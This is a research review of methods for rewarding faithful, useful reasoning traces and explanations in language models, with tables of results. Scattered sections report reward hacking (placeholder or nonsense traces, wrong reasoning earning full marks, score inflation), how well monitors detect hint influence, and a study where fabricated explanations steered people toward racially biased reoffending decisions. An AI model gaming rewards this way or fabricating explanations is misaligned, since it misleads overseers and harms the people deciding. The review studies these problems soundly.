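Yu and colleagues score a trace in two ways. Causal importance measures how far the model's answer depends on what it has written. A program cuts the trace short after each token in turn and makes the model answer at once. At every cut it records the probability of the answer the model eventually chose, and compares this with the probability after the complete trace. The comparison uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is 0 for equal probabilities and can't exceed 0.69 nats, the units of the natural logarithm:

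JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*

causal importance = average JS between the probability at each cut and the probability at the end

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.10 at one cut and 0.95 at the end. Then *m* is 0.525, the two KL terms are about 0.41 and 0.45, and the divergence is about 0.43. If the probability at the cut is already 0.90, the divergence is only about 0.005, because the rest of the trace barely changes the probability. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90 at the trace's midpoint, the divergence would average about 0.22 across the cuts.

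Sufficiency measures whether the trace makes sense on its own. The program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, then asks a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In the coat example, output A's steps lead to 66 with or without the question. Output B's advice to apply the changes in the proper order doesn't help the verifier without the question, because the trace doesn't include the price.

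Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure because a trace can pass with steps missing. It can also pass with a wrong step if the verifier makes the same mistake twice. Switching the verifier to GPT-4.1-mini barely changed the results on the same traces.

### What happened on 40 tasks

The tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Traces that started out weak mostly stayed weak, with a rank correlation between initial and final scores of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

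On a task that involves mirroring and cropping a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its prompt.

If such traces don't help the model answer, it should learn just as well without them. Yu and colleagues repeated the training, this time prompting the model to answer immediately. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote a trace was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So an answer-only reward seems to preserve reasoning only where the reasoning helps the model answer correctly.

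Answer-only training does not always damage explanations. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Results were similar on a harder dataset, the most difficult problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Accuracy there rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

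The traces from that run are longer and more detailed, but not always sound. One problem was to find the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|, which is a square of area 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with two corners outside the region and calculated an area of 4.5 for it, which earns full marks under an answer-only reward.

Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7B version ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, but its causal importance was still close to zero on some. Yu and colleagues tried omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation on five tasks, and it didn't help.

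*Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, cites other work suggesting that training weakens the link between trace and answer. For example, Jia and Mu found that models are less likely to follow a corrupted step after training for reasoning. That finding is ambiguous, because a model that ignores a bad step may simply be good at catching errors.

### When the traces improve without a reward

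Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report a more encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only accuracy and format. They then tested whether a monitor could tell from the traces when a hint had influenced the answer. Their score, the square of Hase and Potts's G-mean, combines detections with false alarms.

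| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in training on every type of data, then mostly levelled off. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the same pattern in earlier work on faithfulness. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, so random fluctuation makes it look somewhat larger than it was.

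The training data made a large difference. Instruction-following tasks, which require a response to satisfy stated constraints, helped even when Xiong and colleagues added them at the end of training. Another 600 steps on these tasks raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.542 to 0.639. Training the same model on science questions alone made it harder to monitor on code. Greater ability didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor.

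These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long traces, whereas Yu and colleagues started from models without that training. The two teams also measured different things. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gain to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model can mention a hint in its trace more often without its answer depending more on the trace.

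### Teaching the model to reason first

One explanation for the weak traces in the 40-task experiment is that the model rarely produced good ones for the reward to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero and had o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the model on those traces without the final answers, then applied the usual answer-only reward. These are approximate scores at the end:

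| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without example traces and reached 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Even a few traces kept the reasoning from collapsing, which suggests that training on an answer-only reward can maintain reasoning the model has already learned but doesn't teach it to reason in the first place. The method does need a source of traces, which in this case was a stronger model.

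### Adding the scores to the reward

Yu and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without example traces, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × sufficiency

reward = score for the answer + β × causal importance

They used one bonus at a time, and a weight of 1 worked best for each. To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten cuts instead of at every token. Either bonus generally raised both measures, and final accuracy was about the same as with the answer-only reward. They show these results only as training curves, without listing final values. Three more runs with a causal-importance bonus weighted at 0.8 also matched the final accuracy of answer-only training, though learning was slower at first. They did not repeat the runs with the sufficiency bonus because calling GPT-4o-mini cost too much.

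A policy could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so that the verifier always has it. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and sufficiency still improved. Neither bonus reliably raised accuracy on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, since a bonus for clear reasoning gives the model no information about how to solve the task.

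With a bonus weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace earns 1 under the sufficiency bonus, as much as a right answer with a vague trace. The causal-importance bonus can't exceed 0.69, so a fully right answer always earns more than a fully wrong one, but this bonus can favour strange reasoning. One puzzle is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with this bonus, the model wrote two lists of unexplained three-digit numbers and answered 557. Asked to count the ones in a binary number, it wrote a number containing eight of them and reported 16. Traces like these can score well because no reader could predict 557 from the question.

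### An independent test, and a reward for the order of steps

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that cutting a trace doesn't show whether the answer changed because the model was following the reasoning or only because the cut removed information. A policy rewarded for sensitivity to cuts can therefore write traces with so little content that its answer is close to a guess, which almost any cut would change.

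They propose shuffling the steps instead, which keeps all the content but breaks the order:

score = log *p*(answer | question, trace) − average log *p*(answer | question, shuffled trace)

A frozen copy of the starting model computes each log probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. The program shuffles every trace twice and rejects orders too close to the original. It then ranks the right answers in each GRPO group by this score and adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to their rewards, while wrong answers get no bonus. With four right answers, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3.

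*CRoS* compares this reward with several others on Gemma-3-4B. The researchers trained the model on number grids and puzzles about family and work relationships. They then tested it on five unfamiliar datasets where reasoning improves accuracy, first with 100 questions per dataset and again with 500. The last column covers a wider range of tasks and shows, among answers that a hint changed, the share whose trace acknowledged the hint.

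| Reward | Accuracy, 500 questions in total | Accuracy, 2,500 questions in total | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 35.9% | 20.2% |
| Answer-only | 41.8% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| With causal importance | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.7% |
| With sufficiency | 43.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| With shuffled steps | 46.8% | 44.9% | 34.0% |

Rewarding causal importance worked badly. Traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the answer-only reward, and an AI judge found that only 30 percent of them explicitly derived the answer. Adding the sufficiency bonus raised the average to 1,376 tokens, but accuracy on the smaller test reached only 38.2 percent.

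The larger test weakens two of the other results. The sufficiency reward scored 2 points above the answer-only reward on the small sample but 3 points below it on the large one. The shuffling reward's advantage shrank from 5 points to 1.3, which is small enough to be chance. The shuffling reward's effect on hints is much larger, and it held up under a stricter count that required the trace to name the hint's source or the supplied answer (26.0 against 13.3 percent). With the larger Gemma-3-12B, the shuffling reward led by 58.4 to 56.4 percent accuracy on 500 questions.

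Unlike the earlier experiment, *CRoS* used Gemma-3-4B itself as the verifier for sufficiency, a weaker choice than GPT-4o-mini, and gave bonuses only to right answers. The outcome also depended on the training data. With training on the number grids alone, the causal-importance bonus raised accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets from 39.2 to 43.4 percent.

The shuffling reward also had drawbacks. The model trained with it followed misleading hints 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for the answer-only model, and was less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. It acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, but it followed so many more that the number it left unacknowledged may have been higher too. If the figures for following and acknowledging hints cover the same cases, it followed a hint without acknowledging it about 14 percent of the time, compared with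 11 percent for the answer-only model.

### Letting another model finish the reasoning

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, test a trace by handing over only part of it. Their method is called reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR). The policy writes a full trace and answer. A program cuts the trace at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length, and a frozen model called the receiver continues from there to its own answer:

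reward = 0.1 × (policy's answer is right) + 1.0 × (receiver's answer is right) + format reward

Not counting format, a wrong answer earns a reward of 1.0 if its trace leads the receiver to the right answer, while a right answer earns 0.1 if its trace does not. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the receiver Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues trained on 3,000 of the harder MATH problems and compared the result with answer-only training on the same data. They report accuracy for single attempts and for a majority vote over 64 answers.

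| Benchmark | Single attempt: before, answer-only, RLTR | Majority of 64: before, answer-only, RLTR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0, 76.2, 77.0 | 82.6, 82.2, 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1, 89.4, 92.0 | 93.3, 92.9, 94.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2, 52.8, 53.5 | 60.8, 61.7, 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8, 11.6, 14.8 | 16.7, 18.9, 21.1 |

RLTR scored higher on every benchmark, by a little on MATH-500 and by more in the majority votes. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, answer-only training raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered majority-vote accuracy. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning that goes wrong in different ways each time. The two competition sets are small, so RLTR's 3.2-point lead on AIME is about one problem. In a separate comparison in the same work, the answer-only model scores 76.8 percent on MATH-500 instead of 76.2, which would leave RLTR almost no lead there on single attempts.

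The receiver's continuation adds about 7 percent to the computation in each training step, but RLTR needed fewer steps. Lee and colleagues estimate that it reached 76.2 percent on MATH-500 after 40 steps, while answer-only training took 100 steps and 2.3 times as much computation.

The results depended on the weights and the receiver. With both answers weighted at 1, single-attempt accuracy was still 77.0 percent, but the majority vote fell to 82.0, no better than answer-only training. With the receiver's success weighted at 0.1, accuracy was 75.8 percent. The reward is meant to favour reasoning that any model can use, but it worked best when the receiver came from the same family as the model being trained. When Lee and colleagues replaced that receiver with a Llama model of similar size, accuracy fell to 74.0 percent, below answer-only training.

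The loss in single-attempt accuracy was clearer with a different policy model. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with a smaller Llama receiver, RLTR scored 45.0 percent on MATH-500 in a single attempt, compared with 50.0 for answer-only training. Its majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts was still higher, at 63.4 percent compared with 59.8. A developer would therefore do better with the answer-only model when generating one answer per problem, but with RLTR when taking a majority vote over 64.

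There is less evidence about the explanations themselves. The receiver became better at finishing RLTR's traces, but the reward trained for that. The advantage held even when the receiver saw only the first 10 to 30 percent of a trace, so the policy was probably not just leaving its answer near the end for the receiver to copy. A policy could still state the answer in its opening lines, and Lee and colleagues report no check for this.

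### Rewarding agreement, right or wrong

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes a very similar method called REMUL, which also cuts the policy's trace and asks other models, called listeners, to continue it. But REMUL rewards the policy when a listener reaches the policy's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Three listeners each continue from three cuts, so the reward runs from 0 to 9.

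The researchers tried this reward alone, and then added 3 points for a right answer. The combined reward still favours agreement, since a wrong answer that every listener reproduces earns 9 points, while a right answer reproduced five times out of nine earns 8. Their final method trains for the two goals separately, using reinforcement learning for agreement and then supervised fine-tuning that scores only the answer tokens.

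They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The figures below are unweighted averages over four reasoning benchmarks. "Hints" is how often the model cited a hint that had changed its answer.

| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hints | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
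| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Agreement, then answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Combining both goals in one reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with answer-only training and barely changed how often the models cited hints. Training for the two goals separately kept most of the openness about hints and most of the accuracy. Models trained with the final method are more accurate than the untrained models, but 1.0 to 1.5 points less accurate than models with answer-only training.

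### Why some studies find a gain and others a cost

The table collects the direct comparisons between an answer-only reward and one that also scores the explanation, including those from earlier sections. If a study used several benchmarks, the figures come from the benchmark named or from an average. The table omits the cold-start experiment by Cetin and colleagues because only their explanation-rewarded teacher saw the solutions.

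| Study and base model | Explanation reward | Accuracy: answer-only, then with explanation reward | Effect on the explanation | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Sufficiency or causal importance | About equal | Both measures rose | None |
| *CRoS*, Gemma-3-4B | Causal importance | 43.6, 35.4 | Hints acknowledged: 18.8% to 10.7% | None |
| *CRoS*, Gemma-3-4B | Sufficiency | 43.6, 40.6 | Hints acknowledged: 18.8% to 13.3% | None |
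| *CRoS*, Gemma-3-4B | Shuffled steps | 43.6, 44.9 | Hints acknowledged: 18.8% to 34.0% | None |
| *CRoS*, Gemma-3-12B | Shuffled steps | 56.4, 58.4 | Right answer with sound reasoning: 23.4% to 29.8% | None |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Receiver reaches right answer | 76.2, 77.0 (MATH-500) | Receiver succeeded more often | None |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Receiver reaches right answer | 50.0, 45.0 (MATH-500) | Not reported | None |
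| REMUL, Qwen3-14B | Listener agreement, in one reward | 54.0, 49.8 | Hints cited: 63.6% to 63.7% | None |
| REMUL, Qwen3-14B | Listener agreement, trained separately | 54.0, 53.0 | Hints cited: 63.6% to 68.4% | None |
| REMUL, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Listener agreement, in one reward | 54.6, 50.6 | Hints cited: 55.3% to 56.3% | None |
| REMUL, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Listener agreement, trained separately | 54.6, 53.0 | Hints cited: 55.3% to 59.2% | None |
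| Qiu and colleagues, vision-language model | Proxy chooses correctly | 72.2, 75.2 (VL-RewardBench) | Rubrics helped other judges | None |
| Ramnath and colleagues, T5-Large | Plausibility, diversity, consistency | 65.9, 66.1 (science questions) | Preferred for 70% of questions, against 23% | Yes |
| Kirchner and colleagues, GPT-4 family | Verifier's score | 80, 60 | People judged solutions faster and more accurately | Yes |

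Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the second model's task. Lee and colleagues' receiver and Qiu and colleagues' proxy must reach the correct answer for the policy to get the explanation reward, so that reward is partly another reward for correctness. REMUL's listeners only have to agree with the policy, which can raise agreement by giving simple wrong answers that all the listeners reproduce. *CRoS* prevents this by limiting the bonus to right answers, but the limit isn't enough by itself, since the causal-importance bonus still caused an 8-point drop under it.

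The results also depend on the choice of tasks. On many of Yu and colleagues' 40 puzzles, the model learned just as well without a reasoning trace, so a reward could reshape the reasoning there without affecting the answer. *CRoS* chose test datasets where reasoning helps, so a reward that shrank the traces to a sixth of their length was bound to lower accuracy. The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured may have a similar cause, since their prover also needed its reasoning to find the answer.

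How the added reward is scaled can determine whether it raises or lowers accuracy. When *CRoS* gave the shuffling score a weight of 1 and used it without ranking it, average accuracy over five difficulty levels was 34.5 percent, below the 38.0 percent of answer-only training. Ranking the scores at the same weight raised the average to 39.8 percent. Differences in log probability vary widely between questions, so without ranking, a few large ones can outweigh the point for a right answer.

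No open comparison used a policy with more than 14 billion parameters, and the two largest policies tested lost accuracy under every version of the explanation reward. Those losses may be due more to REMUL's design than to the models' size. A larger gap in the evidence is that only two of these studies tested the explanations on people. Neither found a clear gain in accuracy.

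## Whether a model can stand in for the human reader

Most of the rewards described so far use a model to read the explanation. But many explanations are meant for people, who may know less than the model or react to different words. Asking people which explanation they like doesn't solve the problem either, because they are often poor judges of what will help them.

### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

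Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Overall, people decided equally well with either kind of explanation, but when the AI was wrong, they were right 63 percent of the time with the similar meals and only 48 percent with the ingredient lists. Even so, 63 percent of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 percent trusted it more. A preference model trained on these choices would have favoured the ingredient lists, although people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

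In a companion experiment, other people had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. Their preferences were the opposite of the first group's, with 62 percent favouring the similar meals, and their accuracy was 64 percent with both kinds of explanation. An explanation can therefore earn a high reward for helping people predict a model's answers, as in Hase and Potts's method, without helping anyone make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it.

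The later experiment that Shu and colleagues cite as evidence of a gap between approval and usefulness is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for them, click to request them, or first decide alone. When the AI was wrong, these obstacles raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, though people with no AI did better, at 49 percent. Ratings of trust and preference fell by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant.

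People found the versions with obstacles more complex, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so approval was again a poor guide to how well people did. But every version used the same explanations, so the experiment tested ways of presenting explanations rather than ways of writing them.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the assumption behind preference models. The researchers gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions with step-by-step plans that language models had written. For each question, people chose which of two plans they expected to help more, then tried to answer the question using one of the two, picked at random. The researchers estimated which plan was more helpful from people's accuracy and speed, adjusting for skill. They then checked how often various signals identified that plan, which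 random guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o judging the plans | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

People did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so individual taste doesn't explain the result. In one question, people had to find how many three-point shots a basketball player makes per game, given that she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-point shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that started from her totals for all 15 games, but only 30 percent of those who used it were right. Everyone who used the other plan, which started by calculating her points per game, was right.

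These figures probably make preferences look somewhat worse than they are. Only about seven people used each plan, so the estimates of which plan helped more are noisy, and even a perfect signal would have scored well below 100 percent. But people's preferences also followed features that have little to do with whether a plan helps, such as how short it was. In mathematics, none of the measured features predicted which plan helped.

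Better ratings can also be easier to demonstrate than better results. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested a language-model interface that explains automated plans. People rated it significantly better than the baseline, but showed only a trend toward reaching an acceptable plan in fewer steps.

### When a model reader carries over to people

GPT-4o's low scores in the table suggest that a model is an unreliable substitute for a person, even when it does the same task with the same tools. Results from other experiments are more mixed.

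*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) trained models to describe things so that a listener could pick them out. The listener was a fixed model, chosen because its success had matched people's success in earlier tests. After training, the researchers replaced it with people:

| Training method | Success with model listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 |
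| Multi-task learning | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Product of experts | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel | 0.88 | 0.87 |

People scored 1 to 12 points lower than the model listener in every case. The same two methods worked best with the model and with people, but their order reversed, so the listener was good enough to rank the methods roughly but not to pick the better of the top two.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) got a better result in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". A model standing in for the reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. Both people and models made better-calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from paragraphs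 by models trained for factual accuracy, meaning that answers they gave a 30 percent chance were right closer to 30 percent of the time. The method probably carried over to people because "a 30% chance" means much the same to a person as to a model, and neither needs special knowledge to use it.

The solutions from Kirchner and colleagues and the explanations from Yang and colleagues also passed tests with human readers, though narrower ones. Tutoring would be a natural next test because students can take an exam after reading the explanations, but Pappone and colleagues did not try their exam explanations on students.

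### Training the simulator on human decisions

Shu and colleagues keep the model reader but train it to predict what people will decide. Their method, HD-RL, uses this decision simulator to provide the reward.

HD-RL was tested on deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post of similar length from the summary. Three leading models then wrote hints for the reader, each beginning with "Look for". The 2,452 volunteers who judged the posts with these hints were right only 51.3 percent of the time. They recognised 61.2 percent of the human posts and 41.2 percent of the AI posts.

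To build the simulator, Shu and colleagues gave each post and its hints to a frozen copy of Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, and took the 5,120 numbers that its last layer produced. They trained five small neural networks to predict from these numbers whether a volunteer would answer "AI", and the simulator averages the five predictions. Training only the small networks reduces the risk that the simulator memorises the 21,263 decisions.

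The policy is another copy of Qwen 3.6. It sees the post but not who wrote it, and produces eight sets of hints for GRPO to compare. If *q* is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a reader will decide correctly, then

reward = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

A *q* of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.89, 0.5 gives 0.31, and 0.1 gives −1.30. The floor of −5 applies only when *q* is below about 0.0025, and it stops one extreme prediction from dominating the group. Because the reward is logarithmic, it increases most when a low *q* improves. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12, although each would lead to ten more correct decisions per hundred readers. Training also subtracts 0.001 for every token, so making the hints 100 tokens longer cancels the gain from raising *q* from about 0.81 to 0.9.

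On posts it hadn't seen, the simulator predicted 71.0 percent of individual decisions, compared with 60.8 percent for a version that saw only the post. This suggests that it responds to the hints and not just to the post's difficulty. Shu and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at 72.9 percent, which is how often a decision matched the majority for the same post and hints. But each combination received only about four decisions, and even random guesses would match the majority of four about 69 percent of the time. The real limit for new decisions is probably well below 72.9 percent, so 71.0 percent looks surprisingly high, and Shu and colleagues don't explain it. The results from people who read the trained policy's hints are better evidence.

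### The randomised experiment

Shu and colleagues compared HD-RL with three other ways of training the same model. In the answer-only version, the policy wrote hints and then its own verdict, earning +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. In the preference version, an AI judge picked one hint from each pair, and DPO trained the policy on those choices. The third version was HD-RL with the simulator trained on 21,263 decisions by Qwen 3.6 instead of by people.

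They randomly assigned 693 people to hints from one of the four policies and collected 7,455 decisions on 678 new posts. The accuracies below are estimates adjusted for the difficulty of the posts, differences between people and the effect of practice. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Training | People | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 230 | 63.7% (60.4–66.8) | 66.6% (62.8–70.1) | 60.7% (56.6–64.6) |
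| Synthetic decisions | 136 | 55.1% (50.9–59.2) | 61.8% (57.0–66.4) | 48.2% (43.3–53.1) |
| Answer-only | 119 | 54.6% (interval not reported) | 61.0% (55.8–65.9) | 48.1% (42.7–53.6) |
| AI preferences | 208 | 51.0% (47.5–54.5) | 57.6% (53.5–61.7) | 44.3% (40.1–48.5) |

HD-RL's lead over each alternative is statistically significant, and most of it comes from the AI posts. A model's own ability may do little to help its readers. The answer-only policy classified 85.7 percent of test posts correctly, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6 percent of the time.

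Shu and colleagues attribute the differences in group size to random assignment, but if people had been equally likely to be assigned to each group, chance would almost never produce groups as uneven as 230 and 119. They may have used unequal probabilities, or some people may have left before making a decision that counted. If people left because the hints were confusing, the groups would no longer be strictly comparable.

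The result also covers a single task. All the AI posts came from one model following one set of rewriting instructions, and the test posts came from the same process as the training posts. The policy may have learned the signs of that process rather than those of AI writing in general. The readers were volunteers on a research website with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to a doctor or loan officer who knows the subject and is responsible for the decision.

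### Why the synthetic reader misled the policy

When Qwen 3.6 made the decisions, it was right 76.4 percent of the time, while people with the same kind of hints were close to chance. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing. If so, it would often answer correctly regardless of the hints, and a simulator trained on its decisions couldn't learn which hints mislead a person.

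One of the AI-written posts pleads for help building a computer processor for a class. Hints from the policy trained on synthetic decisions pointed readers to "emotional vulnerability" and "informal conversational fillers", which suggest a human author. A model that had already identified the post as AI-written could ignore these hints, but a person with no other clue would probably follow them. HD-RL's hints instead pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences".

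The Qwen simulator predicted Qwen's decisions far more accurately than the human simulator predicted people's decisions, with an average log loss of 0.13 compared with 0.50. Log loss is lower when a predictor gives more probability to what happens. Qwen's decisions were easy to predict because it nearly always gave the same answer to the same post and hints. A developer who chose between the simulators by prediction accuracy would therefore have picked the one that trained the less helpful policy.

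However, the experiment leaves open whether a model can imitate human readers. Shu and colleagues say they asked Qwen to act as a human decision-maker, but in their published prompt they only ask it to decide whether an AI or a human wrote the text, without describing how people judge such texts or how often they are wrong. A model given examples of human mistakes might have been a much better substitute and needed far fewer than 21,263 decisions.

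### Hints that contain a verdict

The hints from HD-RL's policy never include whether a person or a machine wrote the post, but their wording can suggest the answer. "Carefully balanced" suggests a machine, and "grammatical awkwardness", which appears in the hints for a human post, suggests a person. A reader could guess the answer from such phrases without checking the post or learning anything about AI writing.

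The volunteers' original decisions suggest that this happens. On AI posts, they were right 65.3 percent of the time when the hints used words associated with AI, such as "polished" or "structured", and 37.3 percent when the hints used words associated with people, such as "typo" or "awkward". The posts themselves may account for some of this difference, since polished posts attract hints about polish. But a simulator trained on these decisions will still reward a policy for working out who wrote the post and then choosing words associated with that answer, which is a subtle form of leakage.

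No group in the experiment saw a plain verdict instead of hints, so the experiment can't show how much the hints contribute. If readers had accepted verdicts that were right 85.7 percent of the time, they would have scored 22 points higher than HD-RL's readers. The experiment also had no group without hints and no group with hints from the untrained model. The 51.3 percent from the first stage is not a substitute, because it came from different people and posts.

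In an experiment on fat content, Buçinca and colleagues found that people were right 46 percent of the time alone, 68 percent with the AI's recommendation, and 74 percent when the recommendation came with an explanation. The recommendation added 22 points and the explanation added 6.

Researchers could test whether HD-RL's hints teach people anything by removing them after a while and checking whether readers still do better than before. Shu and colleagues found that people improved with practice, by about 2 percentage points over ten decisions, but their analysis uses a single rate of improvement for all four groups. Another test would be to keep the phrases that the hints quote from the post and remove the descriptions of them. If accuracy then fell to the level of the other groups, the descriptions must have been revealing the answer.

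If a policy's hints convey its own verdict, readers will also pick up its mistakes. In principle, the logarithm in the reward should make the policy cautious. Suppose it can tell only that a post has a 70 percent chance of being AI-written. If its hints persuade 95 percent of readers to answer "AI", its average reward is about 0.07. If they persuade 70 percent, it is about 0.39, the highest possible. Band and colleagues chose a logarithmic reward for this reason. But GRPO compares hints only for the same post and rescales their rewards, so the large loss from a confident mistake counts for little more than an ordinary loss. This probably removes much of the incentive to be cautious.

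### Rewarding a chosen decision

HD-RL rewards the policy when a simulator predicts that readers will decide correctly. A developer could use the same simulator to reward any other decision, such as buying a product or accepting a refused claim. The policy would then learn whatever wording produces that decision, and the truth would no longer affect its reward.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed that such steering works on people. The four tasks were predicting someone's income, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic content in text. In each task, an AI gave a recommendation and explained it with scores for how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, contributed.

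Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict how a person would respond to a case, a recommendation and a set of scores, using decisions from 42 to 80 people per task. They then started with random scores and repeatedly adjusted them until the predicted decision matched a target. The only other requirement was that the scores add up to support the AI's actual recommendation. The method used no information about the AI's internal workings, so the resulting scores, which served as explanations, did not describe its reasoning.

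In one version, the targets discriminated between groups. For reoffending, the target was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. Other people saw the same AI recommendations with genuine explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. The manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for biased text. For toxic content, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant.

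In the other version, the target was the decision favoured by combining human and AI judgement, which is usually more accurate than either alone. The explanations raised people's accuracy on every task except toxic content, where people were already right more than 80 percent of the time. Fabricated explanations can therefore improve decisions, so rewarding correct decisions doesn't guarantee faithful explanations.

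If the labels are sound, rewarding correct decisions at least prevents a developer from openly choosing a harmful target. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) applies a similar safeguard to statements of confidence. Its training considers both whether a simulated listener accepts an answer and whether the answer is right, and it led to a clearer difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A reward for acceptance alone would have favoured confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

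Readers can't be relied on to notice when a developer has chosen a different target. Li and Yin asked people how transparent, useful, understandable and satisfying the explanations were, and how much they trusted the AI. Neither the discriminatory explanations nor the helpful ones received significantly different ratings from the genuine ones.
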